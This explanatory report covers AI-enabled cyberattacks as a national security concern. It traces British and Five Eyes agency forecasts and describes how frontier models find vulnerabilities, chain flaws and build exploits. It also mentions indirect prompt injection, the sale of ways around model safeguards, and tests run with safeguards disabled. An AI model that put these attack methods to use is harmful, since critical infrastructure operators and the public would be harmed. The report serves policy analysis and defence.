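# AI-enabled cyberattacks as a national security concern: the threat to democracies and critical infrastructure

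## What are software vulnerabilities, and who exploits them?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which artificial intelligence helps find flaws in the target's software, write code that exploits them, or steer the intrusion from one step to the next. Security agencies in several democracies treat such attacks as a national security problem. Governments, elections, power grids, water works and hospitals all depend on software, and AI systems that write code well also tend to be good at finding mistakes in other people's code. Most of the background to this concern predates AI and starts with ordinary programming mistakes.

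### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

Suppose a company's staff log in from home through a gateway, a device that sits between the internet and the company's own network. The gateway's software reserves memory for a user name of up to 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length. If someone enters 80 characters, the software accepts them all and the last 16 overwrite whatever the program kept in the neighbouring memory, an error programmers call a buffer overflow.

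The harm depends on what the 16 characters replace. Florida State University's operating systems course notes, *COP4610*, describe two cases. The characters may replace another piece of data, such as a number that records whether the user is an administrator, or the return address, which tells the program where to continue after finishing its current task. Random text in the return address will probably crash the program, but text that an attacker has chosen carefully can redirect it to do something its makers never intended.

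The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The chosen 80 characters are an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. When the gateway's maker learns of the mistake, it writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Here the patch might be a single line that rejects any name longer than 64 characters. If attackers know of the flaw before the maker has a fix, it is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it a "known" or n-day vulnerability once the fix is out. Attackers can still use it, but only on machines that nobody has updated.

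Many known vulnerabilities remain unpatched. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the latest yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Among 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws on an official US list of exploited vulnerabilities were fully patched, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this to the growing number of flaws that organisations have to deal with. Patching is also slow because organisations have to find every affected machine, and a hasty update can break a system that people depend on. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that an attacker needs only one vulnerability that works, while a defender has to secure every entry point.

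Software flaws can do a lot of damage even after a patch is available. The Code Red and SQL Slammer worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine in the early 2000s, both exploited buffer overflows in Microsoft's server software, according to the University of Illinois' *Buffer Overflow Attacks*. Microsoft had already issued patches for both flaws.

Zero-days are much scarcer. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The count comes from Google's threat intelligence group and includes only detected and disclosed cases, so the true number is presumably higher. Roughly 35% were memory-handling errors, like the 64-character mistake, and 21 of the 90 were in security and networking products. Scarcity makes zero-days expensive. In 2016, the NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* already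 put their price at hundreds of thousands of pounds. Much of that value disappears once a flaw is exposed, because others then build reusable attacks from it, sometimes within days.

### How an intrusion unfolds

An intrusion usually continues through several stages after the attacker gets past the gateway, and a defender can stop it at any of them.

The attacker first chooses a target. This may be a particular company, which the attacker might study for months, or anyone who owns a gateway of the vulnerable make. The attacker then gets in, here by using the 80 characters. This often gives the attacker only the rights of a minor program or an ordinary employee, so the next step is to gain higher privileges, ideally those of an administrator. That can take a second vulnerability, or just a password that somebody saved in a file. With higher privileges, the attacker moves through the network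 from machine to machine, towards the mail server, the customer records or the backups. The attacker can then carry out the aim of the attack, which is to steal, alter or destroy data.

Many break-ins require no new vulnerability, and a good number require no software flaw at all. The 2016 NCSC paper sorts the openings attackers use into flaws, legitimate features that can be misused, and user error. An intruder can get in through an unchanged default password as surely as through a buffer overflow, and with far less effort. Even capable attackers tend to try cheap, widely available tools before spending anything on specialized ones.

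Statistics on real break-ins support this, though they differ somewhat. In Verizon's data, exploits were the first step in 31% of breaches and the abuse of passwords and other credentials in 13%, according to Underhill (2026) in *2026 Verizon DBIR*. The 13% figure understates the role of stolen passwords because it counts only the first recorded step. The software company Passwork notes that credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches in the same data. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, found a similar share for exploits in its 2025 cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives 32% for exploits, 11% for voice phishing (talking someone into granting access over the phone), 10% for access left over from an earlier break-in and 6% for email phishing. In cloud services, the same investigations found that voice phishing accounted for 23% of intrusions,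 stolen credentials for 16% and exploits for only 6%, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

Exploits are the most common way for attackers to get in, but around two thirds of intrusions start some other way. An AI system that could also write a convincing message, try out stolen passwords and find its way around an unfamiliar network would speed up much more of an attacker's work than one that could only find vulnerabilities.

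### Who attacks, and what they want

Cyberattacks can be divided into four kinds. Espionage is secretly copying information. Theft is taking money, or data that can be sold. Disruption stops a system from working, whether for an hour or for months. Physical damage is the rarest, because the attacker usually has to reach operational technology, the computers that control machinery, and use it to damage the machinery. The Stuxnet malware damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran this way around 2010.

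The major state services, those of China, Russia, the United States and a few others, have the money and staff to find their own zero-days and to wait. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least 10 of the 2025 zero-days to espionage groups linked to China, twice as many as in 2024. These groups favour gateways and similar devices at the edge of a network, most of which cannot run the monitoring software used on laptops and servers. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. BRICKSTORM, malware that spies planted on network devices, stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. Organisations commonly keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in is gone by the time they discover it.

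Smaller hostile states have fewer specialists, and their aims differ. North Korea steals large sums to fund its government, and its citizens use false identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies on its behalf. Google linked five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. This is weak evidence of a decline, because Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Iran is better known for disruption. In 2012 the Shamoon malware wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and US officials blamed Iran.

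A government that cannot find zero-days itself can buy them. Of the 42 zero-days that Google could attribute, it linked 18 to commercial surveillance vendors (companies that sell spyware) and their customers. This was the first time in Google's records that it attributed more to them than to traditional state espionage groups. This kind of skill was for sale well before AI was involved, at least to customers with large budgets.

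Criminals want money and mostly get it by cheaper means than zero-days, though they still used nine in 2025, up from five in 2024. In one campaign, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software from at least 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. In late September they wrote to executives at the affected organisations, saying they had the company's data. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's study. Its operators now also target backups, so victims must either pay or rebuild from nothing. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others. In Mandiant's data, the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

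The NCSC's 2016 list of likely attackers includes criminals, industrial competitors, foreign intelligence services, hobbyists, political activists and disgruntled employees, but not terrorists. The NCSC wrote the list for ordinary businesses, so the omission may not mean much. Still, terrorist groups have so far used the internet mainly for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising. They may well want physical destruction more than other attackers do, but they have had little of the skill needed to cause it through cyberattacks.

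These categories overlap. Google's analysts describe one Russian group that does both espionage and crime for profit. Attackers' motives are also a poor guide to the harm they cause, since a gang that locks up a hospital's computers for money still disrupts patients' care.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by programmers. Training sets the values of the model's many internal numbers, called parameters. The most relevant models here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and learn from program code as well as ordinary text.

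On its own, a model of this kind answers questions. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to work towards a goal over many steps, adjusting after each result. This matters for intrusions because they are long sequences of small steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is about agentic offensive frameworks, CISA's name for software that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion.

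A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Developers usually keep their frontier models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. This allows for safeguards, which are measures to prevent or detect misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts, or restrict the most capable versions to customers they have vetted. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can also train it to refuse requests, but anyone who downloads it can try to undo this with further training. The developer cannot see how the model is used on other people's computers or take it back.

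### The agencies, and a change of vocabulary

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and has been the country's technical authority on cyber security since 2016. CISA helps protect the US government's civilian networks and the country's critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health care, finance and transport whose failure would endanger society. The FBI investigates attacks on American victims. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and their cyber agencies often publish advice together.

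Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, test the AI models themselves. The American body, first called the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's website now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

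The latest name comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition of SI, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers exactly the technologies that existing US law calls artificial intelligence. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. When the FBI warned of "SI-enabled campaigns" on 5 December 2026, it meant attacks that use existing kinds of AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains the phrase. Some departments still use both terms, occasionally on the same page.

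## What do national security agencies fear, and how have their warnings changed?

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers mainly by making phishing messages more convincing. By December 2026 it thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks. In between, it published a second forecast and joined the other Five Eyes cyber agencies in warning business leaders.

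### What "almost certainly" means

The NCSC's two forecasts use everyday words in a technical sense. British intelligence analysts choose from seven phrases, each of which stands for a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the ranges:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
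| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts prefer phrases to figures because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more precise than it is. "Realistic possibility" is the easiest phrase to misread because it sounds unlikely, but on this scale it means close to an even chance.

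Analysts can also separately rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. An analyst could call something highly likely with low confidence, meaning that new information might easily change the estimate. The published versions of both NCSC forecasts give probabilities but omit confidence ratings, which would be useful for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

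### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. Its main prediction was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks by improving methods that attackers already used. The NCSC also estimated the uplift for three groups of attackers, meaning how much more they can do with AI than without it. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant".

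| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
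| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On this view, beginners would gain the most, but mainly in the easier parts of an attack. The NCSC thought it highly likely that only attackers with money, expertise and good training data would manage the more sophisticated uses, and it considered highly capable states best placed to do so. It saw a realistic possibility that such states had enough malware to train a model on. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period. The NCSC said a breakthrough could change the outlook, particularly for malware and zero-day exploits.

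In its second forecast, dated 7 May 2025 and covering the period to 2027, the NCSC shifted its main concern from deceiving people to attacking software. The agency judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC was especially concerned about operational technology with weak security.

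It expected these abilities to spread. Companies that sell intrusion tools would almost certainly build AI into them, and skilled criminals were highly likely to work on getting around the safeguards of available models and sell the results to beginners. In the near term, however, only highly capable states could fully use AI in advanced operations.

The NCSC was more guarded in some of its 2025 judgements. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. It thought it unlikely that anyone would automate an advanced attack from start to finish by then. It also saw only a remote chance that all defenders would have AI tools by that date, so there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not.

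### The warnings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, two of them American, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement for company leaders. They wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added.

This forecast is much vaguer than the NCSC's earlier ones. The agencies used none of the seven probability phrases, did not distinguish between kinds of attacker and gave no examples. It is unclear what they expected to happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that the hacking abilities of the most restricted models would be broadly available within the year. Gizmodo's headline, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, goes further than the agencies did,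 since they predicted breaches but wrote that good preparation could stop these from growing into major crises.

British officials gave longer timelines elsewhere. A few days before the joint statement, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale by 2028. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These timelines are compatible with the joint statement if its "months" refers to what the models can do, since attackers may take years to put those capabilities to use.

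The most recent British warning followed an AISI test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The NCSC responded on 1 December with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes in detail. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. "Likely" starts at 55% on the official scale, but "possible" is not on the scale, and the NCSC may not have had the scale in mind when writing a blog post.

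The NCSC also expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027. It told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date, which would seem to include its own forecast of May 2025. But it denied that the test was "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and thought defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

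### The argument in four premises

The agencies don't set out their case step by step, but it comes down to something like this:

1. AI can find vulnerabilities and exploit them, faster or more cheaply than people can.
2. This ability will spread to hostile states, criminals and others who do not have it yet.
3. Important targets are exposed, in that they contain flaws and attackers can reach them.
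4. Defenders repair flaws too slowly to keep attackers from using them.

If all four are true, attackers will probably do more damage to important targets than they do now.

In support of the first premise, New Zealand's NCSC says in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that frontier AI finds and exploits vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, supports the second. It discusses Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The commentary expects this class of capability to spread, because OpenAI already had a specialised cyber model and a Chinese security company had reported progress with its own system. The joint statement of June supports the third premise by describing unsupported systems as "easy targets",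 and Verizon's data on slow patching supports the fourth.

If the first premise is false, the other three still describe a problem, but one that existed before AI, when people exploited old flaws in neglected systems.

Any fear of new attackers depends on the second premise. If it is false, only AI companies, their vetted customers and a few rich states have the ability. Those states can already find zero-days, so their spying might get cheaper, but smaller states, criminals and terrorists would be no better off.

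If important targets were not exposed, attackers would have plenty of exploits but nothing very important to use them on. They could still steal from badly protected small businesses.

If repairs are quick, an AI that finds flaws mostly helps defenders, because they can run the same models and fix the flaws they find. Fast patching would not stop the first attacker to use a zero-day, but it would leave others little time to copy the attack. So whether the first premise helps attackers or defenders depends largely on the fourth.

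The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The third and fourth premises are hardly in dispute, since they were true of many organisations before AI. Most of the uncertainty is about the first two, and it is largely a matter of degree: how well AI works against a real network with people defending it, and how far and how fast the ability spreads.

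The argument also assumes that somebody wants to attack. In 2024 the NCSC rated the intent of states and organised criminals as high, but that of less-skilled attackers as opportunistic. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was highly likely to increase the speed and scale of hostile activity but unlikely to change its goals fundamentally; a spy service with better tools, for example, may well use them only to do more spying.

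### How the early forecasts have held up

The 2024 forecast was that highly capable states would be the first to have AI-made exploits and that organised criminals would get only minimal uplift. However, criminals were behind the first confirmed case. Joyce (2026), who heads Google's threat intelligence group, described it to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*. It was the only zero-day exploit that Google had confirmed was developed by an attacker using AI. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before they could.

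One criminal case and no confirmed state cases do not refute the forecast, and they are weak evidence about whether criminals or states first developed zero-days with AI. The forecast's two years had ended in January 2026, and Joyce described the discovery as recent, so it may have come after that period. States are also better at hiding. Mandiant's cases show that spies often stay hidden for months, whereas criminals who attack many victims at once are likely to attract attention. Joyce inferred that states were doing a lot of research in this area, and expected that other zero-days developed with AI were already in use.

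The reasoning behind the forecast has proved less accurate. The NCSC thought that attackers would need good data to train AI for sophisticated attacks, and that this would hold most of them back. Instead, AI companies trained general models that could do much of the work. According to Joyce, even less advanced models are good enough at finding vulnerabilities when attackers run them inside a harness, which is software built around a model to make it usable for a particular job. The NCSC had allowed for a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. However, it expected AI to give little or no help with moving through a network, which Joyce reported that attacks run by AI agents can now do quickly.

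The NCSC assumed there would be no breakthrough, and it is less clear whether that assumption held. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified at the same hearing as Joyce that the models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If he is right, ordinary progress was enough to overtake parts of the NCSC's forecast.

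The 2025 judgement that AI would improve existing methods, and not create new ones, looks better so far. The criminals Google described used AI to find a zero-day, but attackers were finding zero-days long before AI. The best evidence against the judgement comes from AISI's December test. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen before. Such research could eventually produce new methods of attack, but the models did it on a test network, and the forecast was about real-world attackers. The NCSC had already named one new way in, through the AI systems that organisations connect to their own networks. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that such a system reads, which is known as indirect prompt injection.

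The same test gives more reason to doubt the 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely. A model has now carried out a complex intrusion from start to finish, although nobody was defending the network. Still, "unlikely" meant a probability of 25% to 35%, so even a real attack of this kind in 2027 would not show that the estimate was unreasonable.

The NCSC's broadest prediction, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, is the hardest to check. The agency gave no baseline for measuring an increase. In 2024 it wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a war or a growing backlog of unpatched systems, so almost any year with more or worse attacks would appear to confirm the prediction.

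### What the public cannot check

The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, but readers can't tell which judgements depend on which sources. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. The 2024 forecast partly did this by stating its assumption about breakthroughs.

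The June statement offers less evidence. CyberScoop points out that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources or methods, and they cited no public evidence either. They may have known about attacks they could not discuss, or they may have read the same test results as everyone else. Some official material clearly draws on what AI companies say about their own products. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, cites Anthropic for the claim that Mythos can turn zero-days into working exploits, then states as fact that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

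A more extreme case came on 2 December 2026, when three US bodies, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The officials said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The companies had disclosed the discoveries privately, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). This secrecy is reasonable because the details might help attackers, but it left outsiders guessing how serious the problem was. Experts told Geller (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

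The agencies' advice reveals little about what they know. In June they recommended connecting fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, dealing with outdated equipment, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach. They admitted that these steps "are not new", and CyberScoop found the guidance largely the same as it has been for decades. The advice is still fairly safe to follow, because the same steps protect against attackers who don't use AI. The recommended speed did change. In December the NCSC wanted organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", while the median in Verizon's data was 43 days.

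### Who gains from alarm?

Agencies and AI companies both have something to gain from these warnings. A company that says its model is too good at hacking for general release is also advertising the model. Gizmodo notes that Anthropic widened access to Mythos after it had begun preparing to sell shares to the public. Joyce warned Congress about faster attackers, then described Google's security products as part of the answer. Among the agencies, CISA had lost a third of its staff by June 2026 and faced proposed budget cuts of more than $250 million. The NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience alongside its November warning, although that money would presumably go mostly to the organisations at risk rather than to the NCSC.

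A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a motive to exaggerate, and some evidence casts doubt on that motive. Alarm has hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, made the company suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all users. Industry also does not always play up the danger. Meserole, for example, testified to a steady trend, though a company that fears regulation has a reason to sound calm.

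The agencies have also passed up chances to sound more alarming. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, described the new models as an opportunity for defenders and said they were finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The NCSC's early errors mostly understated the threat. In 2024 it predicted that AI would give organised criminals minimal help with exploits, a forecast that an agency trying to frighten people into funding it would be unlikely to make.

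Even sincere officials with no budget to defend have good reason to warn early, because people blame an agency that fails to warn of a serious attack, but few remember a warning about an attack that never came. This is a reason to expect some bias, more in their claims about when attackers will use AI models than in their claims about what the models can do. AISI can test a model and publish the result, but no test can show when an attacker will use it.

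## How does an AI system find and exploit a vulnerability?

The agencies' first premise is that AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities faster or more cheaply than people can. A model may not need special training in hacking to do this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the first version of Mythos to attack software. It attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

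### Reading code for wrong assumptions

A language model learns to program by predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of existing code. Its predictions improve when it tracks what the code does as well as how it looks. To predict the line that follows a calculation, for example, it helps to track what the calculation produced, how much memory the program has set aside and what other parts of the program will do with the result. A person checking code for mistakes has to track the same things.

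Many vulnerabilities arise because a program can do something its programmer assumed it never would. In the earlier example, the programmer who wrote the gateway's login code assumed that user names are short. The line that reserves the memory and the line that copies in the name each look reasonable alone, and the program works for every employee, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the flaw. To find it, a reader has to ask what happens if the name is longer, then notice that the code never checks the length. Models' training data includes many examples of code with length checks, along with published accounts of what happened when one was missing.

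Real cases are usually harder. The two lines may be in different files, written by different people years apart, and an assumption that was once true can become false. FFmpeg, a video-processing program that nearly every major video service relies on, contained a harmless mistake from 2003. In 2010, developers reorganised the surrounding code and turned the mistake into a vulnerability, which nobody noticed until Mythos Preview found it 16 years later.

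### The agent's loop

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code (the text the programmers wrote) on a machine cut off from the internet and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel on different files, so they don't all report the same flaw.

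An agent searching the gateway's software would probably start with the login code. It reads the code and suggests that a name of more than 64 characters may overwrite neighbouring memory. It then writes a small test that submits names of 10, 64 and 80 characters, and runs it. If the shorter names work and the longest one crashes the gateway, the suggestion was right, and the agent writes a report with the steps for repeating the crash. If the gateway rejects the long name, the agent must have overlooked a check. It goes back to the code to find that check and to see whether another route to the same code, such as a password-reset page, avoids it. The agent may repeat this process many times before it reports a flaw or gives up.

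Another copy of the model then checks whether the flaw in each report is real and interesting. This filters out flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

Many commercial products, probably including the gateway, come without their source code. For these, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program, search it for flaws and check any suspected flaws against the original. They report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, but published no details that outsiders could check because the makers had not yet fixed any of them.

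### Why a crash is such a useful signal

Because a language model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist, Anthropic's researchers look for a crash as evidence that the flaw is real. They also use Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, to catch overflows that do no visible damage. They sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all 112 were real.

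Trying many times is worthwhile when success produces a clear signal, such as a crash, that software can check for in moments. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. This would be of limited use if a person had to read 300 reports to find the good one. In practice, the gain from repetition is smaller because the attempts are not fully independent. A model that makes an error analyzing a piece of code once may make the same error every time.

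The same signals are well suited to training models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and its developer adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when a computer can score the attempts, since people are slow and can be fooled. Ordinary programming provides similar signals, because code either passes its tests or fails them. This may be partly why skill at coding carried over to hacking without special training.

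A successful login can also be a signal. If an agent gets into the gateway as an administrator without a password, something is clearly wrong, even though the program may never crash or misuse memory. This is a logic bug, meaning that the program runs as written but the code doesn't do what its author intended. Automatic tools have always struggled with logic bugs because they can't determine what a login page is for. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it does, and it found several ways to log in without a password. They also concede that for logic bugs they lose their near-perfect check on whether a report is true.

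### What random testing misses

Tools called fuzzers were finding crashes automatically long before language models existed. They feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and record which ones crash it. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. A fuzzer would probably find the gateway's flaw very quickly, because any long enough name triggers it, so using a frontier model for this would waste money.

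Fuzzers do much worse when only an unlikely input triggers the flaw. Suppose the gateway misbehaves only when a four-byte number in a request has one particular value. A random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it. Someone who reads the code can see which value the program checks for and test it directly. The FFmpeg flaw also needed an unlikely input, one that pushed a counter far beyond what an ordinary video produces. Fuzzers missed it even though FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

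Google's Big Sleep, an agent from its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, was an early example. In October 2024 it found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, and the developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw. They had helped Big Sleep, however, by pointing it to recent changes in the code and asking it to look for similar mistakes. In August 2025 Google announced the agent's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities, a small number compared with what AI systems found the following year.

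### From a crash to a working attack

After finding a flaw, an attacker must judge whether it matters, turn it into an exploit that works reliably and, often, combine it with other flaws. AI models have improved more at some of these steps than at others.

Even experts can misjudge a flaw from the code alone. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old overflow in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, that let an attacker on the internet take complete control of some machines. Anthropic's researchers write that they might at first have dismissed it, because a standard protection normally blocks this kind of overflow. The protection did not cover this piece of code, and they noticed only because the model had built a working exploit.

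Building an exploit takes more than causing a crash. In the gateway example, 80 random characters that crash the program are a proof of concept. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the flaw, not that an attacker could do harm with it. To take over the gateway, an attacker must choose the last 16 characters so that they send the program to a particular place in memory. Modern systems make this difficult by shuffling where things are in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which place to choose. A wrong guess crashes the gateway and may alert the company. Because an attacker may get only one try, reliable exploits are worth more than ones that work only occasionally.

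An attacker can get around some of these protections by chaining flaws together. One flaw might let the attacker read a little of the gateway's memory, which reveals how the system has shuffled it. The attacker can then use that information to exploit a second flaw that overwrites memory. Neither flaw would achieve much alone. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine where it already had ordinary user access.

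Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 gives an idea of where the progress has been. The figures in this table come from Carlini and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 150–175 at the lowest level, about 100 at the next | 595 over both levels |
| Full control of a program, from the same starting points | 0 | 10 |
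| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits for 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw, out of 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview caused perhaps two or three times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, but it produced at least ten times as many working exploits. Earlier models could often trigger a flaw but get no further. The two outside benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, support this finding from Anthropic's own tests. ExploitBench also repeats the more advanced steps with several different memory layouts, so a lucky guess doesn't count. ExploitGym is less realistic because its standard runs switch off security protections, but some of its 898 flaws probably can't give an attacker full control, so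 a score of 157 is better than it looks.

Exploits for known flaws matter because a patch shows attackers where the mistake was. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. The model may have read about some of these flaws during training, but the researchers doubt that this explains the result because it wrote equally complex exploits for new flaws. They also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This anecdote is not a controlled test, but it describes the kind of help that would matter most if beginners had access to such a model.

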